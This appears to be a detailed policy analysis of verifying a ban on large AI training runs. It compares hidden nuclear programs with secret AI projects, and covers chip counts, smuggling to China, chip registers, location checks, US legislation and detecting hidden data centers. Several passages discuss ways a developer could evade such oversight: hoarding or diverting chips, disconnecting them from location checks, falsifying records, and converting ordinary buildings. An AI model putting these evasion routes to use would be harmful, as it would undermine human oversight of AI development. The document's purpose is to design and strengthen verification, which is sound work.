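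In the most damaging false alarm, American officials believed by 2002 that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, partly because it had tried to buy thousands of aluminum tubes that some analysts thought were for centrifuges. The tubes were for artillery rockets, and after the 2003 invasion investigators found that the program had ended in 1991. American agencies had underestimated the program before the 1991 Gulf War.

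The United States also raised a false alarm about North Korea. In 1998 it suspected that a large underground site at Kumchang-ri would hold a nuclear facility, but American inspectors found empty tunnels when they visited in May 1999. Even a positive sample can mislead inspectors. The IAEA detected highly enriched uranium in Iran but later concluded that most of it probably came from contaminated parts that Iran had bought from Khan's network.

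Analysts who found the right site could still misjudge what was happening there. The National Research Council reports that American intelligence identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before China's first nuclear test in 1964. But analysts underestimated the plant's capacity and thought it was at least three years away from making material for a weapon. India's 1974 test surprised American agencies even though they knew which facilities supported the work.

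### Why centrifuges leave so few traces

Centrifuge plants release very little uranium. The gas inside is at lower pressure than the air outside, so a small crack lets air in rather than uranium out. A 1999 IAEA study, which the National Research Council summarizes, estimated that a plant making one weapon's worth of material a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of enriched uranium a year.

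The study tested whether a network of 26 air-sampling stations could find a secret plant in a million square kilometers of the Middle East. It searched only the 15% of that area close enough to roads, power lines and towns to support one. The stations would probably detect a reprocessing plant across 85% of the searched area, because reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap. They would probably detect a centrifuge plant across only 2% of the searched area, or about 3,000 square kilometers, even at the highest assumed release.

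Researchers have looked for other signals. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, calculated that the motors of 1,000 centrifuges emit radio waves that a receiver could detect 0.5 to 3 kilometers away. Even at 3 kilometers, covering all of Iran would take more than 50,000 receivers, and the operators could shield the building. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols*, suggested searching for the chemical plant that turns uranium into gas, because it may be easier to detect than the centrifuges it supplies. Kemp (2016), in *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, reported that no government or agency had yet deployed a robust system for detecting nuclear programs from environmental traces.

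Export controls have limits too. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly every state could now build basic centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp found 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp told MIT News (*3 Questions*) that most countries with this ability had chosen not to build weapons, and that Libya and possibly Iraq had failed mainly because their institutions managed research badly. He concluded that governments should do more to address countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

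### Is enrichment hard to hide?

Supporters of an AI treaty sometimes cite enrichment as an activity that states can't hide. The National Research Council came close to this view in 2005 when it judged that a secret weapons program "very likely would not escape early detection." It based this partly on the fact that the United States had learned of every known program well before the country involved had a weapon. Kemp's work suggests that states can hide enrichment, since a plant that fits in a cafeteria and emits almost nothing should be easy to miss.

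Both can be right, because a weapons program is much larger than its centrifuge hall. It also needs uranium, a conversion plant, machine shops, weapon designers and usually foreign suppliers. South Africa's secret program employed about 1,000 people over its lifetime, though never more than 300 at once, according to the council. The council thought even an experienced state would need several hundred people to keep a program completely secret. Outsiders have many chances to notice a program of that size, although any one building may go unnoticed for years.

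Baker's review supports this interpretation. The older safeguards failed to detect secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, and Yugoslav research and South Korean purchases aimed at weapons. Yet each program was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. Baker counts seven countries that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. None acquired one while still a member, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

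That result depended partly on luck and on Iraq's slow progress. Baker describes Iraq as having nearly developed a weapon despite inspections. If its scientists had started a few years earlier or managed the project better, the older system might have failed completely. The statement also covers only treaty members. Israel, India, Pakistan and South Africa were outside the treaty when they built weapons, although the United States had suspected all of them early.

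Future nuclear programs may be harder to detect. Allison and Herzog argue that AI systems, 3D printing and cheap design software could replace some of the specialists and large workshops that exposed earlier programs. Their model sets the world's ability to detect programs at 50 and states' ability to evade detection at 20, then simulates how quickly the gap might close. They chose these values to illustrate the argument, so the model cannot predict when that would happen. The model assumes that detection improves in jumps after a crisis while the tools for hiding improve steadily, which fits the history of safeguards after Iraq.

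### What governments did after discovery

Discovery ended some programs quickly. Israel obtained decisive evidence about the Syrian reactor in spring 2007 and bombed it in September, probably before it began operating. Libya handed over its equipment within months of discovery. Iraq had to accept inspections because the UN Security Council had made them a condition of the ceasefire.

Other countries continued their programs for years after coming under suspicion. International pressure stopped South Africa from testing in 1977, but the country built six bombs during the 1980s and admitted this only in 1993. Pakistan's program was apparent by the mid-1970s, and Pakistan acquired a weapon even though the United States cut off aid in 1977 and again in 1979. American scientists inspected Israel's Dimona reactor about once a year from 1961 to 1969, but Israel kept them out of most key areas, and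 the visits then ended by agreement. Iran's Natanz site survived for almost 23 years after its exposure, through UN sanctions, sabotage and two major diplomatic agreements.

Strong allies, useful trade ties or existing weapons protected some of these programs. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 made Pakistan more valuable to the United States, which resumed aid. North Korea had already tested two nuclear weapons when it showed Hecker its centrifuges, so an attack would have been much more dangerous. A state program is therefore considerably less likely to be stopped than to be found.

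A military attack can also push a program further into hiding. Iraq's Osiraq reactor was under safeguards when Israel bombed it in 1981. Soon afterward, Iraq began a secret enrichment effort with many more people and much more money than before. How much of this expansion the attack caused is still disputed, but the attack didn't end Iraq's interest in a bomb.

South Africa later showed how much inspectors can establish when a government cooperates. It gave the IAEA its production records, access to any relevant site and interviews with former staff. The agency recalculated the enrichment plant's daily output and found no evidence of missing uranium. But the margin of error was close to 25 kilograms, about 5% of the declared stock, and the IAEA considers 25 kilograms enough for a first weapon.

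### Iran since the 2025 strikes

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors knew best, and ended most inspections. The IAEA withdrew its staff by the end of the month, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law.

Iran had 9,875 kilograms of enriched uranium on the day the attacks began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, according to the IAEA's last estimate. The 60% material contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as enough for a first weapon. Enriching uranium to 60% takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, so a fairly small plant could do the rest. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, this stockpile likely survived the strikes.

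Inspectors do not know where all of Iran's enriched uranium is. In February 2026 the IAEA noticed regular vehicle traffic on commercial satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its 60% uranium. Iran refused its request to visit. Further American and Israeli attacks began on February 28. By June the agency had inspected only the Bushehr power plant and could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was or whether enrichment had stopped. It had also lost track of Iran's centrifuges, because inspectors had been unable to enter the workshops that made them since Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1 in February 2021.

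Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began first. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported in November, 17 months after the declaration, that the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels.

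Diplomatic pressure has so far failed to restore access. In September 2026, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Inspectors visited Bushehr again that month but no other facility. In November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*).

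Iran's uranium also shows why a stockpile is harder to find than a factory. The National Research Council notes that a house-sized building could hold enough material for hundreds of weapons, would need few staff, and would give off little radiation detectable beyond about 100 meters. Producing the material takes more people and equipment for longer. Inspectors who lose track of existing material may never find it, even if they have a good chance of noticing a new plant.

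### What carries over to AI training

An illegal training run would share several features that exposed nuclear programs. Like Libya's centrifuges, it would depend on specialized suppliers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that data centers need many specialized components besides chips, so the manufacturers of those components could help reveal a hidden data center. A run would also involve many insiders, though AI agents could reduce their number. Building a large data center from scratch takes a year or more, which gives outsiders time to notice the construction, as they did in Syria.

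There would be much less time to detect a secret AI project, however. Syria's reactor took six years to build, and Iraq worked on enrichment for nine years without producing a bomb. A developer that already had chips and a suitable building could finish a training run within a year, so a 13% yearly chance of discovery would catch a much smaller share of AI projects than of nuclear ones. North Korea's plant is a worrying precedent because its builders installed the equipment in an existing building in about a year and a half.

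AI training can resemble a centrifuge plant or a reactor, depending on the compute threshold. A run of 10^24 FLOP draws about as much power as a centrifuge plant that makes enough material for ten bombs a year. A run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days gives off 300 to 400 megawatts of heat, more than the plutonium reactor that the National Research Council thought practically impossible to hide. But heat from a reactor in an unexpected place is hard to explain innocently, whereas many lawful data centers and factories produce heat similar to a training run's.

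A single particle of highly enriched uranium can show that someone enriched uranium in a room years earlier. Training a forbidden AI model leaves no comparable trace, and the owner of the chips can erase the logs and remove the model. Scher concludes that AI research looks harder to detect than its historical counterparts, because chips and data centers are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

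Lawful uses of the same equipment also make secret AI training harder to identify than secret uranium enrichment. Centrifuges can make fuel for power plants as well as material for weapons, but inspectors can measure whether the uranium has been enriched past the permitted level. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so an undeclared stock is alarming in itself. AI clusters have many lawful uses, so finding one would prove little unless the law required its owner to declare it.

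Accounting for chips would leave a gap similar to South Africa's. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could reduce the untraced remainder to around a million, or about 5% of the total. The uncertainty in South Africa's uranium was also about 5%, which was enough for about one bomb. A million H100-equivalents in one place could perform more than 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, although it would be hard to gather them all in secret.

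Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying limits on AI training, provided governments prepare. They would need secure ways to check how chips have been used without exposing trade secrets, and an initial inspection system whose powers they could expand quickly. Nuclear inspection powers expanded much more slowly. Countries adopted the Additional Protocol 27 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, and only because Iraq had come close to a bomb under the older rules.

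## Obtaining AI chips after a ban

A hidden AI project cannot make its own chips, whereas a government that wants a nuclear bomb can build basic centrifuges in its own workshops. The project has to use chips it owned before the ban or get more from someone else. Chips are the easiest input for governments to restrict because few companies can produce them.

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, put its market share at 80–95%. Nvidia relies on other companies for manufacturing, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few of them there are:

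- Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of the most advanced processors. It also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory.
- SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only makers of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep an AI processor busy.
- The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon.

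Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier chips would currently be too large and complex to build in secret. If governments lost track of new chips, they could halt production at a handful of sites.

That control works only if manufacturers know who their customers are. According to reports that Grunewald and Fist cite, TSMC made 2 to 3 million processors that ended up with Huawei, a Chinese company under US sanctions. That was enough for 750,000 to 1.1 million finished AI chips.

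China also has its own chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation, which makes AI processors for Huawei. A Chinese state program could use these chips even if every foreign supplier cut it off, but they would slow the program down. Grunewald and Fist estimate that the best American chip was two to three times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2025. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by then, only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

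### Chips that companies already own

A violator's easiest source of chips is the stock that exists when the ban begins. Researchers can trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner (see the nuclear comparison). Of the other 4.5 million, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

About a million chips are likely to remain untraced. Most of them probably belong to ordinary companies and universities that never announced a purchase, and are not in secret data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten treat one million as a rough upper limit on the number of chips in the largest hidden cluster.

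The figure is imperfect even as an upper limit, because known owners can also hide chips. If owners falsely reported 1% of the traced chips as scrapped, 157,000 chips would disappear from the records. Those chips could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4. A chip's location may also be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI had matched only 15% of the world's frontier chips to specific data centers, although it was looking only for large ones.

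The count is uncertain. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. That error was as large as the entire unaccounted remainder. The percentage also implies that the total of about 20 million is in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is probably different.

Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the 20 million figure describes the end of 2025 and the total grew at the same pace, the world will have about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A reasonable estimate is that 1 million to 2.5 million of these would be unaccounted for, spread across many owners. The low end applies if researchers could trace every new chip, and the high end if they missed the same share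 as before.

A long gap between the announcement of a ban and its start would give companies time to hoard chips. At the recent pace, factories would produce about 10 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2026. A buyer who diverted 1% of that output would have 100,000, more than three times what a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

### How many chips smugglers moved to China

The closest precedent for acquiring chips after a ban is smuggling under US export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Chinese companies still wanted the chips, and smugglers supplied many of them.

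In a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In 2023 they had given even odds that a concerted effort would move more than 12,500 that year, so the trade probably grew much faster than they expected. A search of three Chinese websites turned up 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, though some listings were probably fake.

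Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. Smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025.

The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then discounts those that may be false and scales up for unreported smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of Chinese sellers by the amount each might sell, which gives a median of 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the first result depends heavily on the assumption that about 25% of smuggling becomes public. Epoch AI based that share partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because there is no direct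 measure for chips.

Trade records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the largest US smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those servers may not have contained AI chips, but the estimate also leaves out chips smuggled by other routes.

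### What smuggled chips cost

Journalists have reported prices for three large orders. The table lists the original price where the seller gave one, and otherwise uses Scher and colleagues' figure of $31,000 per H100.

| Size of order | Total paid | Paid per chip | Original price per chip | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 chips | $103 million | $51,500 | $25,000 | 2.1 |
| 2,400 chips | $120 million | $50,000 | $31,000 | 1.6 |
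| 4,800 chips | $230 million | $47,900 | $37,500 | 1.3 |

Buyers paid nearly the same amount per chip in all three, so the multiples differ mainly because the original prices do. Some of that difference may come from servers and networking equipment in the orders. A multiple of about 1.6 is a fair central estimate, and Epoch AI uses 1.5 to 2. Grunewald and Fist thought smuggled chips didn't cost much more than legal ones, and found that delivery in 2024 took weeks rather than months.

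The 29,000 H100s needed for a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $1.45 billion at $50,000 each, instead of $900 million. The extra $550 million would strain a startup but not a large technology company or a government.

The multiple is small compared with the price increase for smuggled cocaine, partly because AI chips are already expensive. The legal risk was also limited, because Epoch AI notes that selling the chips is not illegal within China, so only the people who got them there broke the law. Chinese buyers could use the chips openly and earn money from them. C4ADS (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify public universities and research institutes that had acquired restricted chips.

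Enforcement was also weak. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, while the markup on the three orders in the table was about $150 million. Grunewald and Fist report that a single American export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

### Prosecutions and sentences

US prosecutors have since pursued some of the biggest suppliers:

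- They indicted people connected to the server maker Supermicro for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Epoch AI reports that at least $510 million worth allegedly reached China in April and May 2025 alone.
- A Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network*, they and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips over about eight months.
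- In October 2026, police arrested the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026).
- On December 8, 2026, a court unsealed an indictment of a Chinese electronics executive who allegedly diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company (PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026)).

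The maximum penalties are severe, but actual sentences may be much shorter. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reported that the Texas businessman faced up to 10 years in prison and that another defendant in the same investigation faced up to 20. Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026) reported that a California court sentenced a man to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips. One case is weak evidence of the average sentence, but a smuggler who expected a year in prison might accept that risk for a share of a $50 million markup.

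### What exposed the smugglers

Sellers revealed themselves by looking for customers. They advertised online and talked to reporters, who could then count vendors and ask about prices. A project that bought chips only for itself would avoid this exposure, although its suppliers might still talk.

Inventories revealed the largest gap at Megaspeed, which had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025. Nvidia's checks of its data centers found only about 86,000. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections and that Nvidia had then stopped selling to it. *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports his testimony that Nvidia had begun to suspect Megaspeed wanted some boxes left unchecked. Huang also said Nvidia had found no proof that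 Megaspeed smuggled chips. Some of the missing 50,000 processors may have been in places Nvidia had not checked.

Inspecting a delivery once is not enough. The $120 million order in the table was large enough to trigger a mandatory Nvidia inspection, but the chips left for China some weeks after reaching a Malaysian data center.

Big suppliers seem more likely to be caught than small ones. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of allegations. A project that avoided big suppliers would need about 12 orders of 2,400 chips to get 29,000 chips. If each order had an independent 25% chance of exposure, which is a guess, the chance that at least one would be exposed would be 97%. The real figure is probably lower because the same broker might handle several orders.

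Smuggling schemes also tend to be exposed late. The Hao Global scheme ran for eight months, and the guilty pleas came a year after it started. A buyer who received chips early could have finished a 100-day training run before the investigation ended. Still, catching a supplier reveals past shipments, so police might trace the chips to the buyer before the project had time for a second run.

### Would prices rise under a worldwide ban?

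Export controls left an enormous legal market outside China, and smugglers needed only a few percent of the chips sold there. A manufacturer could honestly lose track of that share. Huang told the Senate that the smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer." If most governments joined a ban and required every new chip to go to a monitored site, smugglers would have to steal chips or persuade an owner to falsify records. If a few countries stayed outside the ban and could still buy chips, smugglers would get them there instead.

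Sellers would then charge much more per chip, especially for small orders. Suppose an employee at a monitored data center faces a 30% chance of conviction and would pay $20 million to avoid prison. The expected penalty is $6 million, which adds $6,000 to the price of each chip (about a fifth of the legal price) if the employee steals 1,000 chips, but $600,000 (about 19 times the legal price) if the employee steals only 10. A thief would therefore want to sell many chips at once, but a larger theft is easier to notice.

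Demand would fall at the same time. Most buyers of smuggled chips in China could run them in an ordinary business, but hardly anyone would want a chip they had to hide everywhere. Legal prices might also drop, since the largest buyers could no longer use their chips for frontier training. According to Epoch AI, black-market demand similarly appeared to fall in July 2025, when the United States again allowed sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

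Buyers' budgets set another limit. The company in the earlier example expected to earn $3 billion from a model that cost $1.2 billion to train, of which $900 million was for chips. It would lose money if chips cost more than three times the legal price, even if it paid no one extra for risking prison. A government might pay far more for the same chips.

Under a well-enforced worldwide ban, an order of several thousand chips could plausibly cost two to five times the legal price, compared with about 1.6 times under export controls. This is a guess, because no such market has ever existed. At those prices, 29,000 H100s would cost $1.8 billion to $4.5 billion. A project would probably have more trouble finding that many chips than paying for them, so chips already owned before the ban are a more serious problem than chips bought afterward.

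### Chip registers

A chip register would record the serial number, owner and location of every AI chip from the factory onward. Koopmanschap and Barten would combine it with a presumption against transfers to unmonitored sites. They consider this combination technically sufficient for new chips today, although they did not study the legal and commercial obstacles. They also left out consumer graphics cards, which would be much harder to register because so many people own them.

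Inspectors would not need to check every chip. If they pick chips at random from the register and ask to see them, then

chance of finding a gap = 1 − (1 − missing share)^(chips checked)

If 1% of a company's chips were missing, inspectors who checked 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If 37% were missing, as the Megaspeed figures suggest, checking 10 would give them a 99% chance. The inspectors have to choose which chips to check, because an operator who made that choice could hide any number of missing chips.

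Small thefts of chips are hard to recognize in a worldwide register. Suppose a project has diverted 29,000 chips from a register of 50 million. A random check of 5,000 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one diverted chip and would include about three on average. But if 0.5% of the records contained innocent mistakes, the same check would also produce about 25 false alarms. Inspectors would have to investigate every discrepancy, and an operator could pass off a theft as a clerical error. An accurate register is therefore more useful than many inspections.

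A register would not include chips that owners had hidden before it existed. Governments would have to find those chips through sales records, informants and searches for the buildings that house them.

### Location checks

Location checks could alert an authority between inspections that a chip has been moved. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply that only it could have signed. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds or less means the chip is probably no more than 500 kilometers away. A dishonest owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster than light.

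*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes early versions of chip location checks as accurate to within a few hundred miles. That is usually enough to show that a chip is in the wrong country, though the result may be ambiguous near a border. It is much less helpful against a company hiding from its own government, because a circle with a 300-mile radius is larger than Texas and the check doesn't show what the chip is computing.

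Someone training in secret would also disconnect the chips. The authority would know from the missed location checks that chips were missing, but not where they had gone. Tang and Tran therefore see location checks mainly as a way to decide which chips to investigate. The authority would have to require an explanation for every chip that stopped responding, including broken ones.

Nvidia already has monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence. In December 2025, the company described it as optional and said its chips contained no tracking hardware or remote off switch. According to Nvidia's technical description, the software supports the H100's generation and later ones, but only the two newest generations can prove cryptographically that a chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered. The older chips would be easier to keep in a hidden cluster.

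On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). This requirement gives the US government something to audit even without a new law.

### The Chip Security Act and related US bills

The US Congress is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to check where exported AI chips are. The department could choose inspections, statements from companies or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially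 infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them.

Two related bills would restrict supply. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and their equivalents for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would limit sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, including ASML's.

On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills to the annual defense bill. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker who had to approve, and Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. The three bills had not become law by December 4, but they are much more likely to do so than the Sanders-Casar bill.

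*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by someone without legal training, points out weaknesses in the version of the Act that a House committee passed in March. That version allows "periodic" inspections, which an operator might be able to predict, and gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. If chip production keeps growing at its recent pace, the world could have more than 100 million H100-equivalents by then.

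The bigger gap for a ban on training is that the March text covers only chips that companies export or transfer abroad. An American company hiding from the US government could use chips that had never left the country, and the act would not require anyone to track them. To close this gap, Congress would need to extend the requirement to domestic chips and to those already in use.

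## What a hidden data center reveals from outside

Chip tracking misses chips that owners hid before it began, so an enforcer also has to search for the buildings that hold them. A data center needs a building, power and a way to get rid of heat, and satellites, aircraft and power meters can detect signs of all three. These signs are not unique to AI training, so their value depends on how many other buildings show them. That number rises quickly as the site gets smaller.

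### Construction

Optical satellites photograph the ground in reflected sunlight. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with ten-meter pixels, sharp enough to show when someone clears land or puts up a large building. Commercial images with pixels of 50 centimeters or less show individual pieces of equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at the lowest price, one set of images of the contiguous United States would cost about $120 million, which a government could afford but most research groups could not.

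The same report follows the construction of a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A free image taken the day before the company announced the project in October 2024 showed the outline of the site. The following April, the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so analysts get many chances to photograph one before the roof goes on. The foundations may show how many rows of computers the owner plans to install.

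From above, a finished data hall looks much like a warehouse. Trucks and loading bays around the edges of a building suggest that it is a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centers may look too generic to identify without a known location, and that smaller ones can occupy existing buildings. Such conversions involve little visible construction, which is how North Korea's centrifuge plant escaped notice.

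### Cooling equipment and the 10-megawatt limit

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten report that a 10-megawatt site can fit in a building of 2,000 square meters. Its cooling system has to remove about 5 kilowatts of heat per square meter of building, roughly five times the power of full sunlight on the roof. Equipment that can do this is hard to fit indoors. The table summarizes their analysis of what an observer would see.

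| Size of site | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Rare on small buildings: 3% of US commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-sized offices |
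| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Ordinary packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody deliberately hides them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. A wide range of these smaller sites could still exceed a low compute threshold. For example, a site with 1,000 H100s, whose chillers would look normal on a hospital, would reach the 10^25 FLOP limit of the Sanders-Casar pause in about 290 days.

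The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program for recognizing data centers in satellite images. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the two smallest was a university cluster.

Four misses are weak evidence of a sharp limit. A method that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could lie anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

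False alarms could be a bigger problem than misses. The United States has 5.9 million commercial buildings (Parshall 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, inspectors would be sent to 5,900 buildings with no hidden data center.

### Epoch AI's survey of known sites

A survey by Epoch AI shows how well satellite images reveal AI data centers when their owners are not hiding them. It covers 96 data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. Analysts look for a combination of outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation, where grid power drops to a lower voltage.

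The search usually starts with company announcements, news reports, social media posts or other databases of data centers. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the analysts found a large area of cleared land there and matched the buildings to those at an Amazon site in Indiana. They found Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for a Meta site. Once they know about a site, they look for its permits, which often list the backup generators.

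Epoch AI estimates a data center's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. About 80% of the group's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. The analysts first estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin because they had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

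Images can also show whether a site is running. In Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, analysts judged that a building in Virginia was operational because its cooling fans showed colored streaks, which appear when the blades are moving.

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its survey covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%), well above the 15% in the older count cited earlier. Most of the missing capacity is probably not hidden, because the survey concentrates on the largest sites, on the United States and on data centers that opened in 2024 or later. Epoch AI says that sites under 100 megawatts could together account for a significant amount.

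A more troubling problem for an enforcer is that a large site can lack the most useful sign, cooling fans outside. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious ones, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

### Heat

Thermal cameras measure infrared radiation, which increases with temperature. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run constantly and the cooling system removes heat as fast as they produce it. An office, by contrast, usually warms up in the morning and cools at night.

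Older thermal satellites are too coarse to pick out a small data center. A thermal pixel from Landsat 8 is 100 meters across, so a building of 2,000 square meters blends into its surroundings. The British company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 with 3.5-meter resolution, which would put about 160 pixels on the same building.

Heat reveals no more than cooling equipment does about what the chips are doing. SatVu (2025) demonstrated its technology with a thermal image of cooling systems and substations at a large bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Factories that run around the clock could also look similar to an AI data center. Thermal images are probably most useful for checking whether a suspicious building is in use, especially if its owner says it is empty.

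### Electricity from the grid

A power company can see a large, steady load that a satellite would miss. Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that the load alone would do much to identify a hidden data center. They argue that a 10-megawatt site would resemble a bitcoin mine, a paper mill or a chemical plant, and that a 100-kilowatt site would be indistinguishable from millions of ordinary commercial customers.

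Parshall is more optimistic and analyzes sites with as few as 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unregistered. With cooling, such a site uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 average American homes. That would stand out on a household meter, so only commercial and industrial customers would need checking.

The most useful measure is the load factor:

load factor = average power ÷ peak power

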